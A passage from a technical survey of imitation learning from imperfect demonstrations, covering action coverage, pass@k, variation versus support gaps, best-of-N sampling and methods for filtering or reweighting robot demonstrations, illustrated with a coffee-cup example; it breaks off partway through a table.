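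Under the proposition, at least half of all possible datasets lead to failure when there are fewer than 1/(20ε) recordings, which is five here. The risk in this example is higher. There is an 85% chance that four recordings all show the first action, and that chance stays above one half for up to 16 recordings. A clone trained on such recordings always takes the first action and earns 0, which is 0.02 less than the demonstrator. Every other policy that uses only actions in the clone's support also earns 0.

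Running the clone does not help either. It earns 0 on every attempt, whichever of the other two actions is the good one, so no number of attempts can show which it is. In the worst case, a learning algorithm can do no better than choose between the two untried actions with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for the best policy.

This clone's average reward is only 0.02 below its demonstrator's, yet it has no action coverage. Average reward weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it, so a rare action hardly counts, even one that earns 50 times the demonstrator's average. Fine-tuning is meant to make such an action common, but it can do so only if the clone takes the action in some attempts.

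The proof holds only if the clone gives unrecorded actions a probability of exactly zero. A neural network usually gives such an action a small probability, perhaps because it has learned the action in a similar situation. An engineer can also add random actions, but Wagenmaker and colleagues show that uniform noise is an inefficient way to do this. They propose posterior behavioural cloning, which adds variation where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain.

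### How rare is too rare

Even if a clone gives an action some probability, the action may be too rare for fine-tuning with reward to reinforce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only responses that contained it. Qwen2-7B started out producing the quotation in about 3.5% of responses. It made no progress for about 40 training steps, then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size and generation, but the researchers tested the effect of the starting probability by changing it directly. Models first trained on the quotation learned quickly, and models first trained to avoid it failed.

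*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a more precise condition, based on experiments in a small artificial setting. Fine-tuning processed attempts in groups, and the outcome depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new action. When this number was too low, fine-tuning strengthened the model's existing habits, but above a threshold the model learned the new action and applied it more widely. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck, so a single training run could be misleading.

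A more informative reward can remove this obstacle. When Clay and colleagues scored responses by how few edits would turn them into the quotation, fine-tuning could teach behaviour that the model had practically never produced. This can't happen in the three-action example because its rewards give no partial credit. In the cup task, a reward for speed might gradually shorten the pause in B until the motion became A, even if no recording contained A. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any fine-tuning method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward evaluations to improve much on the original model.

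### Coverage in language models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied a related measure for language models. Their *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where x is a prompt and y a complete response. It is the share of the demonstrator's responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the demonstrator does, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues proved that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well, with a number of samples on the order of N.

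Apart from a constant, cross-entropy (the cloning loss for language models) is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a few responses with extremely low probability can dominate it. The coverage profile measures only how often the ratio is large. If ten cup recordings contain seven Bs, three Cs and no A, the clone gives A zero probability, and the KL divergence from demonstrator to clone is infinite. The coverage profile is 0.10 for every N above 1, because the demonstrator chooses A 10% of the time.

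In an artificial task of finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted whether at least one of N responses would be correct better than the KL divergence did when N was large, and about equally well when N was small. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not depend on length. They explain these results with a theory in which a model trained on the cloning loss can reach good coverage long before it closely matches the demonstrator in KL divergence.

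The demonstrator's true probabilities are usually unknown, so researchers estimate coverage with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

Chen and colleagues show that cloning tends to produce good coverage, while Wagenmaker and colleagues show that it can fail completely. The two theories seem to conflict mainly because they define coverage differently. The coverage profile tolerates the loss of a small share of the demonstrator's responses, but action coverage requires every action in every state. If an action is absent from 100 recordings, the demonstrator probably takes it less than 3% of the time, so losing it changes the coverage profile very little. The loss is harmless if the demonstrator has other good actions,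 but it matters if the missing action was the best one.

The cup example shows the limit of the guarantee. Chen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator gives good responses with a reasonable probability. If that probability is 10%, the share of good responses that go missing can be up to ten times the share of all responses that go missing. The clone without A has lost 10% of all the demonstrator's responses, so the guarantee allows it to lose 100% of the good ones, which here means every A.

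The settings differ too. Chen and colleagues analyse complete responses made of tokens, while Wagenmaker and colleagues mainly study small robot datasets and continuous actions. One remedy in *The Coverage Principle* is to normalise the size of each training update. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that this would not solve their problem. Normalising changes how a model learns from the recordings, but in the three-action example the good action never appears in them.

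### Actions that training drops

A flexible model trained for long enough with the cloning loss should keep every action in the exact situation where someone recorded it, but it may not use the action in other situations. If the only recording of A has the cup 1 cm to the left of the mark, the model may learn to use A only when the cup is there.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found signs of this in robot policies. They trained diffusion policies on five simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and a larger model on 65 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. To measure pass@k, they reset the simulator to the same starting position and ran the policy k times. As training went on, the ordinary success rate (pass@1) kept rising or levelled off, while pass@k for large k peaked early and then declined.

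Both trends can occur together because success became more uneven across starting positions. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time from each of two positions. Its overall success rate is 50%, and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If later training raises the success rate from the first position to 100% and lowers it from the second to 4%, the overall success rate rises to 52%, but pass@8 falls to 64%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task and compared their actions for the same new observations. The policies grew more alike at first, then diverged as each fitted its own recordings more closely. Prediction error on new data rose most for observations that resembled few of the recordings. The policy may have had little to copy for those observations, so this evidence does not cleanly separate missing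 actions from missing states.

The decline affected later training. Sun and colleagues compared an earlier version of each policy with the final one, which had a similar success rate but a lower pass@k for large k. They collected the same number of attempts from each version, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy. On a threading task, the new policy's success rate was 37.1% with the earlier version's attempts and 32.1% with the final version's. On putting away a mug, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%. A high pass@k did not always make up for a low success rate, and much earlier versions sometimes did better and sometimes worse, depending on the task and the amount of fine-tuning.

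Language models show a similar trade-off. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues argue in *TailSFT* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of responses that a model already produces easily, which takes probability away from other useful ones. Their method skips the training examples on which the model has improved most since training began. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark, it lowered OLMo-3 7B's pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4% but raised pass@16 from 74.7% to 78.8%. Reinforcement learning that started from models trained this way reached a final pass@1 up to 3.9 points higher than when it started from ordinarily fine-tuned ones. But on OMEGA-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method left pass@16 at about 33%.

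Fine-tuning with reward can also drop a good action that the clone had kept. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. In its example, the initial model needs no more than six samples on average to produce the best response. During fine-tuning, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and REINFORCE may then need exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. A penalty for moving away from the initial model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is too weak to protect the best response. The paper shows that penalising distance from a recent version of the model, and updating that version repeatedly, does prevent it.

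## Telling variation from missing actions in a given dataset

The cup demonstrator's average reward is 0.40 below that of D, the best action, partly because the demonstrator is inconsistent and partly because D is missing from the demonstrations. Two datasets with the same average reward can differ completely in how much of the gap each cause accounts for, and the two causes need different fixes. Discarding poor demonstrations reduces inconsistency, but it can't add D to the dataset.

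### Two definitions

Pfrommer and colleagues call the loss from inconsistency *variation suboptimality* and the loss from a missing best action *support suboptimality*. Write R(o, a) for the reward of action a in situation o, and S(o) for the demonstrator's support there. The two gaps are then

$$\text{variation gap} = \max_{a\in S(o)} R(o,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\left[R(o,a)\right]$$

$$\text{support gap} = \max_{a} R(o,a) - \max_{a\in S(o)} R(o,a)$$

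A demonstrator has either kind of suboptimality in a situation if the corresponding gap exceeds some chosen δ above zero.

The formulas printed in the paper differ from these in two ways. They use "arg max", which gives the best action, but the subtraction needs that action's reward. They also average under the learned policy, whereas diagnosing a dataset requires the average under the demonstrator. The two averages are the same if the policy is an exact clone of the demonstrator, but they can differ after fine-tuning. The printed formula would then give a variation gap of zero for a policy that always took A and −0.10 for one that always took D, even though the recordings had not changed.

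Adding the two gaps gives the total shortfall, because the best reward in the support appears once with each sign and cancels:

$$\max_{a} R - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[R] = \Big(\max_{a} R - \max_{a\in S} R\Big) + \Big(\max_{a\in S} R - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[R]\Big)$$

Neither part can be negative, since adding choices can't lower the maximum and an average can't exceed the maximum. For the cup, 0.40 = 0.10 + 0.30, so a demonstrator who always did their best would recover three quarters of the loss. The identity holds in every situation, so it also holds on average across situations.

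### Where the definitions strain

Under a literal reading of the definition of support, some missing actions do not count as missing. Suppose an operator's hand scatters around the intended position in a bell curve. Every position then has a probability density above zero, so the support gap is always zero, even though the hand would land at least five standard deviations off in a given direction only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

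Language models have the same problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a model's output layer normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so every finite response has a nonzero probability too. They count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds a threshold. A model that answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 100 responses, and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

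The threshold can change the diagnosis. If an action needs a probability of at least 5% to count as supported, A counts and the split for the cup is 0.10 + 0.30. With a threshold of 20%, A no longer counts, the best reward among supported actions falls to 0.7 and the split becomes 0.30 + 0.10. A sensible threshold depends on how many attempts later training can make. With 20 attempts in each situation, a clone has an 88% chance of trying A at least once, but only a 2% chance of trying an action with a probability of 0.1%. *MInTRL* (2026) uses two thresholds for language models, because a response can be too rare to appear in sampling but still likely enough for the model to learn from if someone supplies it.

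A simpler rule, which needs only the recordings, is to set a minimum number of examples for each action. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies such a rule to treatment decisions for children on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. An action with too few examples in similar situations keeps its original probability, and the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-supported actions. With 100 recordings of the cup decision and a minimum of 20, A's ten examples would be too few, so A would stay at 10%, B would rise to 90% and the expected reward would be 0.72.

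Both gaps also depend on the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the cup ends up on the mark, actions A to D all get 1 and both gaps are zero. If D always spills some coffee and a spill reduces the reward by 0.3, D gets 0.7 and only the variation gap is nonzero. In Pfrommer and colleagues' simulated vehicle tasks, the demonstrator's failure to brake mattered only when the reward penalised final speed.

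### Good parts in different demonstrations

The definitions treat an attempt as a single decision. In a longer task, the best behaviour may consist of parts that nobody recorded together. Suppose two operators each pick up the cup and put it down, earning 0.5 for a good step and 0.2 for a poor one:

| Attempt | Grasp | Placement | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | Good | Poor | 0.7 |
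| Operator 2 | Poor | Good | 0.7 |
| Unrecorded combination | Good | Good | 1.0 |

If both grasps leave the cup in the same position, both operators face the same decision when they place it. The recordings contain the best grasp and the best placement, so if we analyse them step by step, the whole shortfall of 0.3 is variation. If we analyse whole attempts instead, the whole shortfall is a missing behaviour, because the recordings contain only two ways of doing the task and both earn 0.7.

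A clone that chooses each step from the current observation would combine the two good steps in a quarter of its attempts. A clone that predicts the whole attempt as one chunk would reproduce only the recorded combinations, and one with enough memory to follow a single operator's style might do the same. If the two grasps leave the cup in different positions, the recordings contain no good placement from the position that the good grasp leaves, so even a step-by-step clone would have to generalise.

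*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of recombination *trajectory stitching*. Training methods that estimate future reward can sometimes stitch trajectories. Once such a method learns that a position leads to a good placement, it can give credit to every action that reaches that position, even in an attempt that ended badly. A model trained to imitate complete sequences has no example of the combination to copy. Some benchmarks isolate this ability. In one that *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) uses, each demonstration stays inside a small region of the environment, so a route across several regions has to combine parts of different demonstrations.

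On real robots, parts of different recordings rarely fit together exactly. In *NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026), one model proposes a short sequence of actions to connect two recorded observations, and a second model predicts whether those actions will reach the target. The method keeps a connection between two successful attempts only if it shortens the task. If a recorded attempt has 120 steps left, a 10-step connection to a point 60 steps from the end saves 50. Policies trained on both the original recordings and the new connections had a success rate 24 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative on sweater folding and 18 points higher on dish racking, in 50 trials per task from paired starting positions. Recombination probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because the connecting actions are new and some lead out of failed attempts.

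### Repeating demonstrations from the same start

The most direct way to look for variation is to return the robot and the objects to the same positions, have the operators repeat the task several times and score each attempt. Pooling attempts from different starts can be misleading. Suppose every attempt earns 0.9 when the cup starts near the mark and 0.5 when it starts behind an obstacle. With equal numbers of attempts from each start, the best pooled score is 0.2 above the average, even though scores from the same start don't vary at all.

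The highest of a few scores is partly due to luck, so consistently high scores over repeated runs of a method are better evidence than one high score.

Hidden causes are harder to rule out, because two starts can look identical to the robot and still differ. Suppose half the cups are full and the camera can't show which. A fast motion gets a reward of 1.0 with an empty cup and 0.2 with a full one, while a slow motion always gets 0.7. An operator who knows which cups are full moves fast with the empty ones and slowly with the full ones, for an average of 0.85. In the recordings, every fast motion gets 1.0 and every slow one gets 0.7, so the operator seems inconsistent and moving fast seems always better. But a clone that always moved fast would average 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get by always moving slowly.

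Giving a model more information can expose this problem. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small model to choose between two candidate action chunks from a robot policy. Average success on four simulated tasks was 80.3% when the small model received only the current observation and 82.3% when it also received recent observations and actions. The difference is small, but it suggests that the current observation lacks something relevant to the choice.

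### Retraining on the best demonstrations

A second test trains a new clone on only the highest-scoring demonstrations from each start. Selecting across all starts at once would fill the new dataset with easy cases. In the cup example, keeping the top 10% leaves only A and raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.90. Keeping the top 70% leaves A and B and raises it to 0.73. The new clone should be compared with one trained on a random sample of the same size, since a smaller dataset can itself lower performance.

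An improvement is good evidence that the dataset contains variation, but a failure to improve is only weak evidence that it doesn't. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a policy trained on the fastest episodes in DROID, a collection of robot manipulation recordings. Those episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the full collection, but the policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything, possibly because many of the fast episodes showed tasks that are easy to do quickly. Such episodes would not teach a policy to do the other tasks faster.

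Some methods try to identify the good actions without scores. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in proportions that differ between demonstrators. The method learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action and uses those predictions to estimate how likely the action is to be optimal. It needs at least one answer from an expert to tell which of the two policies is the optimal one. The method assumes that the data contain optimal actions, so it can help with variation but can't detect that D is missing.

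### Plotting best-of-N

The third test draws N actions from the clone and takes the best. In the cup example, the result falls short of 0.9 by 0.2 if every draw misses A, and by another 0.4 if every draw is C:

$$\text{expected reward} = 0.9 - 0.2\,(0.9)^N - 0.4\,(0.3)^N$$

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

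The curve's total rise of 0.30 is the variation gap. Its limit is the reward of the best action that the clone ever takes, so if training has dropped A, the curve levels off at 0.70 instead. Comparing the limit with the rewards of the best demonstrations from the same start can reveal that an action is missing.

In a simulator, the test can cover whole attempts or a single decision. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, did both with Cosmos Policy, a model that generates actions together with images of their predicted results. They ran 24 household tasks, each from 30 fixed scenes, with 16 attempts per scene. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% with one attempt to 71.4% with four and 77.4% with 16. The gain differed widely between tasks. The share rose from 70% to 100% for turning off a faucet, which points to variation. It stayed at 63.3%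 for moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, so more than a third of those scenes had no success in 16 attempts.

One experiment tested single decisions by restoring the simulator to 48 recorded states, trying 16 sampled action chunks from each, and letting the policy finish every attempt. Choosing a chunk at random gave 68.9% success, and choosing the one with the best outcome gave 79.2%. The whole difference came from six states, because in each of the other 42 the chunks either all succeeded or all failed.

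That estimate includes luck as well as chunk quality, because each chunk was tried only once and the policy's later actions were random. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three of the household tasks with several continuations of each chunk. When a chunk was chosen and scored on the same continuation, best-of-16 appeared to add 10.2 percentage points, and the measured gain kept rising with N. When it was chosen on three continuations and scored on a fourth, the gain was 0.9 points and stayed flat as N increased.

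The second figure probably understates the true gain because it comes from only three continuations. Gao, Cao and colleagues used 17 continuations on another benchmark and estimated that 24% to 52% of the same model's apparent gain was real. Their remedy, choosing using some trials and scoring using others, would work equally well for repeated demonstrations.

Outside a simulator, a learned scorer usually has to pick the action before the outcome is known, and a poor scorer can flatten the curve or make it fall. On Lift, a simulated task of picking up a block, Wagenmaker and colleagues measured 71.0% success for an ordinary clone. Best-of-N lowered this to 59.4% with a scorer trained on 1,000 attempts, and to 68.1% with one trained on 2,000. Better actions did exist, because a scorer trained on the same kind of attempts reached 82.7% when it chose among samples from a policy with a wider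 range of actions.

Yuan and colleagues tried 17 scorers, and none improved success by more than 0.9 points over a single sample. They attribute much of the shortfall to scorers failing to identify successful actions. Repeated trials by Gao, Cao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that there was little real difference between the samples.

A random choice from the same candidates is a useful control, since it has the same expected result as drawing one action. In the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, the policy alone succeeded 78.8% of the time, a random choice between two chunks 77.5%, and their scorer 82.3%. The 1.3-point difference between the policy alone and the random choice can only be noise, so a similar amount of the scorer's gain might be noise too.

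### Comparing with an outside reference

If D earned 0 instead of 1.0, the support gap would fall from 0.10 to zero, but none of the results so far would change. The demonstrations would still average 0.60, retraining on the best ones would still give 0.90, and the best-of-N curve would still level off at 0.90. All three tests use only actions that the demonstrator or the clone takes, so they can't show what other actions would earn. They can rule out a better missing action only if the reward has a known maximum and the best demonstrations already reach it.

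Finding a support gap therefore requires a source of actions outside the recordings. In a simulator, a planner could search over many possible motions. If speed matters, the source could be a faster replay of the demonstrations. *SAIL* (2025) ran imitation policies on real robots at up to 3.2 times the demonstrated speed, and *SpeedTuning* (2026) reports speed-ups of more than 2.4 times over ordinary clones. A successful fast replay shows that the recordings are missing faster actions that work, but it can't reveal a better route because it follows the recorded path. A person could also record the task with a handheld gripper, which is faster than operating a robot remotely.

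Deliberate exploration can reveal missing paths. Gao, Cao and colleagues found that chunks sampled from the same state were almost identical, ending a median of 0.15 to 0.35 cm apart on the household tasks. They then shifted the policy's chunk by about 2, 5 or 10 cm along each axis. When they chose the best shift on some continuations and scored it on others, its success rate was 4.5 to 16 points higher than the original chunk's, depending on the model and task. The largest shifts lowered success by 7 to 14 points on average, and the best direction varied from state to state, so an engineer who looked only at the average effect would have concluded that nothing was missing. The policy's samples lacked these better actions, but the demonstrations may have contained them, so an engineer has to check the recordings before blaming the demonstrator.

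The reference must also earn more reward, not just be different. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) compares ways of generating candidate actions, such as adding noise or rephrasing the instruction, by how close the candidates come to a known correct action. If that action comes from a demonstration, this measure can show that a clone has lost the action, but not that an undemonstrated action would earn more reward.

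With language models, a second model can serve as the reference. Wu and colleagues compared a base model with ProRL, a version further trained with reward. On hard graph-colouring problems, the base model solved 12% in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per problem both solved all of them. The base model could already find the solutions, but did so too rarely. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, so some solutions were effectively missing from the base model.

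A reference that fails to beat the demonstrations is only weak evidence that no better action exists, because its search may have missed one. A reference that beats them can also mislead, since a planner may use information the robot lacks, such as the cup's weight, or a motion that works only in the simulator. To avoid such motions, *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) keeps simulated training close to what a real-world policy already does. In the idealised version, training recovers the best policy that uses only actions the real-world policy might already take, so it would still leave out D.

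### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| From the same start, some methods repeatedly score higher than others | Variation | Give the better demonstrations more weight, or fine-tune with reward |
| Scores differ between starts but hardly at all within them | Difficulty | Compare attempts only within a start |
| The best action seems to change at random, but becomes predictable with more information | Hidden cause | Add memory or another sensor |
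| Best-of-N rises with true outcomes but not with a learned scorer | Weak scorer, or luck in the outcomes | Score on fresh trials, then retrain the scorer if the gain remains |
| Best-of-N levels off below the best demonstrations from the same start | The clone has lost an action | Record more demonstrations, or change the training |
| Different demonstrations do different parts of the task well | Missing combination | Stitch the parts together, or train with estimates of future reward |
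| An outside reference beats both the best demonstrations and best-of-N | Missing action | Record new methods, or explore beyond the demonstrations |

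## Dropping or reweighting demonstrations before training

When inconsistency limits a clone, the better actions are already in the recordings, so an engineer can improve the clone by changing only its training data. In the cup example, the engineer could discard every recording of C, but real demonstrations don't come sorted into A, B and C. Methods for sorting them differ mainly in the information they require. Some use only the recordings, and others also require the identity of each demonstrator, a few trusted recordings, the success or failure of the clone's own attempts, or the reward each recording earned.

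### Using only the recordings

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without any labels or rewards. Their method, DemInf, favours demonstrations that add to the mutual information between states S and actions A:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The second term penalises actions that are hard to predict from the state, such as an operator's random hesitations. Alone, this term would give a perfect score to a robot that never moved, so the first term rewards a variety of actions across the dataset.

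DemInf compresses each state and each action chunk into a short vector and compares every recorded state-action pair with its nearest neighbours. A pair scores well if other pairs with similar states also have similar actions. The method then averages the scores over each demonstration and drops the demonstrations with the lowest averages. It doesn't drop individual moments, because some essential ones are hard to predict. In the Square task, for example, the score was lowest while the gripper was closing on the nut.

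On the 300 robomimic demonstrations of the Can task, filtering with DemInf beat training on all the data by more than 10%. In a real-world task, putting a pen in a cup, operators made deliberate mistakes in half of the 60 demonstrations. A policy trained on the half that DemInf ranked higher did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on all 60. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the policy needed the extra data, even from poor demonstrations, to learn useful visual features for this harder task.

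Predictable behaviour isn't always effective. An operator who nudged the cup across the table the same way every time would get a good score. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem in a real task, where a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and placed. The researchers then changed how the bin's weight was distributed, which made sliding unreliable. DemInf rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations lower, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

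Agia and colleagues report that choosing demonstrations by intuitive quality measures sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. Human quality ratings did not perfectly predict policy performance either. On the robomimic tasks, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the highest ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's lower-rated selections did as well or better.

The two studies also differ on whether filtering the Square data helps. Filtering with DemInf gave better results than training on the full dataset, but in the CUPID experiments, removing almost any demonstration lowered success. The DemInf study trained a plain behavior-cloning policy and the CUPID study a diffusion policy, so the same demonstrations may harm one kind of policy and help another.

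### Using operators' identities

If the dataset records who made each demonstration, an engineer can use the method of Pan, Lu and colleagues, which judges how good an action is by predicting who took it. This works because skilled people supply most of the optimal actions. If two people record the same number of actions, one acting optimally 90% of the time and the other 10%, the first person supplies 90% of the optimal actions and 10% of the suboptimal ones.

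The method starts with guessed percentages, trains the scoring model, uses the model's scores to update the percentages, and repeats. It then trains a new policy in a simulator, with the scores as the reward. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with six demonstrators who acted optimally between 10% and 90% of the time, this policy earned about 6,085, compared with 1,342 for plain cloning. Training in a simulator doesn't explain the difference on its own, because GAIL, an older method that also does this but treats every demonstration as optimal, earned 1,387.

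Demonstrators of similar skill are harder to separate. If the two people acted optimally 15% and 5% of the time, the first would supply 75% of the optimal actions but also 47% of the suboptimal ones. With six demonstrators in this range, only 43% to 79% of the actions that the first-stage model labelled optimal really were, depending on the task. The second stage raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%. The datasets also suited the method, because the researchers built them by mixing exactly two policies, as the method assumes. Real operators have their own habits, and a model could learn to recognise those that have nothing to do with skill.

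### Comparing with a few trusted demonstrations

An engineer who can vouch for ten good demonstrations can look for others that teach the same thing. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, do this with *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their method, QoQ, computes the gradient g of each recorded action's log-probability, which is the direction in which training on that action would push the clone's parameters. After scaling the gradients to length one, it compares each recorded step with the set V of trusted steps:

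$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')\cdot g(s,a)$$

A high score means that learning from the recorded step would also make at least one trusted action more probable. QoQ uses the best match rather than the average because a good grasp has little in common with a good placement. It then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the N highest-scoring demonstrations. Choosing individual steps instead tended to select many similar grasps and leave out the reaching motions.

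The researchers tested QoQ on 100 recordings of a robot grasping a banana, 40 of which were failures. Using ten trusted successes as a guide, QoQ selected data in which 83.6% of the recorded steps came from successful attempts, up from 58.7% in the full dataset. The resulting policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. The researchers helped QoQ by setting N, the size of the selection, to the true number of successes. They found that N affects the results, because a small selection covers fewer situations, and they recommend trying several values.

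QoQ in effect measures a demonstration's quality by its influence on the cloning loss on trusted data. That loss poorly predicts which of two policies will succeed more often, but it may be good enough to separate failed demonstrations from successful ones. It can't identify demonstrations that are better than the trusted ones because they do the task differently.

Another approach keeps the imperfect data but adds an explanation of what is wrong with it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to describe in words the task progress at each recorded step, whether the action is good and how the robot should move. A small language model learns to predict these descriptions from the state and action, using both expert and imperfect data. The policy then imitates the expert data, with an extra penalty when its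 action makes the expert's description less likely.

On BlockPush, where a robot pushes two blocks to their targets, the critiques raised success from 34.4% for cloning the expert data alone to 47.2%. Three methods that weight or select demonstrations by their resemblance to expert data reached 3.6% to 28.4%. But on five of the study's eight tasks, at least one of those three beat the critique-trained clone. The rules also contain knowledge about each task that the other methods lack. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the descriptions on a box-closing task, success fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as plain cloning. With the same small language model, descriptions from OpenAI's o4-mini did no better than shuffled ones, so for now the method depends on someone writing good rules.

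### Using the clone's successes and failures

A demonstration can succeed and still teach a method that the robot can't repeat reliably. A person may manage to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a clone's slightly less accurate grasp lets it slip. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the clone's own attempts to find such demonstrations. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

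1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions during training.
2. Run each version on the task and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether the attempt will succeed.
4. Average its predictions over each demonstration, and drop the demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's attempts.
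5. Train a new policy on the rest.

A classifier can memorise quirks of one version's attempts, so the researchers train several and keep the one that best predicts the outcomes of a different version. On a peg task with six mixtures of successful human and scripted demonstrations, the method raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. Without the check against a different version, average success was 88.5%. With only ten attempts per version for training the classifier, it was still 92.0%. On four real tasks with a two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

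Demo-SCORE judges a demonstration by the states it passes through, which can confuse a cause of failure with something that merely accompanies it. CUPID traces the clone's actions back to the demonstrations that taught them. It estimates how expected reward would change if a demonstration ξ counted slightly more in training:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

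Here τ is one of the clone's attempts, H is its length, and R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence function I estimates how much the recorded step (s, a) raises the log-probability of the action a′ that the clone took in state s′. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely, and CUPID removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

In the recycling-bin task, the original policy always slid the bin and failed every time after the weight changed. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used because its classifier needs some successes to learn from. CUPID needed only the failures, which it traced to the sliding demonstrations. After CUPID rebalanced the data, the new policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 attempts.

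In another task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations mostly paired a white background with the horizontal pull, and the original policy often relied on the background to choose the direction. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing demonstrations that led to this reliance, while Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute failures to the book on top.

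CUPID used 25 attempts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. Computing the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy. Each score estimates the effect of removing one demonstration on its own, so the scores ignore overlap between demonstrations. If only two demonstrations show a certain movement, removing either may do little harm, but removing both would leave no example of it.

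### Weighting by reward

With a reward for each recording, an engineer can make better recordings count more without discarding any. Let q(a) be the demonstrator's probability for action a in some situation, and give each recorded action a weight w(a) above zero. The weighted cloning loss is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\,w(a)\log\pi(a) = Z\left[-\sum_a \frac{w(a)\,q(a)}{Z}\log \pi(a)\right], \qquad Z=\sum_a w(a)\,q(a)$$

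The expression in brackets is the ordinary cloning loss for an imaginary demonstrator with probabilities w(a)q(a)/Z, so the best policy has those probabilities. The same argument applies to flow matching, because weighting each training example's squared error is equivalent to drawing examples in proportion to w times q.

If the new policy then generates the data for another round with the same weights, its probabilities are multiplied by w again. After E rounds they are

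$$\pi_E(a) = \frac{w(a)^E\,q(a)}{Z_E}$$

where Z_E makes them add up to one. Pfrommer and colleagues use this result with w = exp(αR), where R is the reward and α controls how strongly training favours high rewards. With α = 5, a recording of A gets a weight of 90, B gets 33 and C gets 4.5. The cup policy changes as follows:

| Rounds | A (reward 0.9) | B (reward 0.7) | C (reward 0.3) | D (reward 1.0) | Expected reward |
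|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0% | 0.60 |
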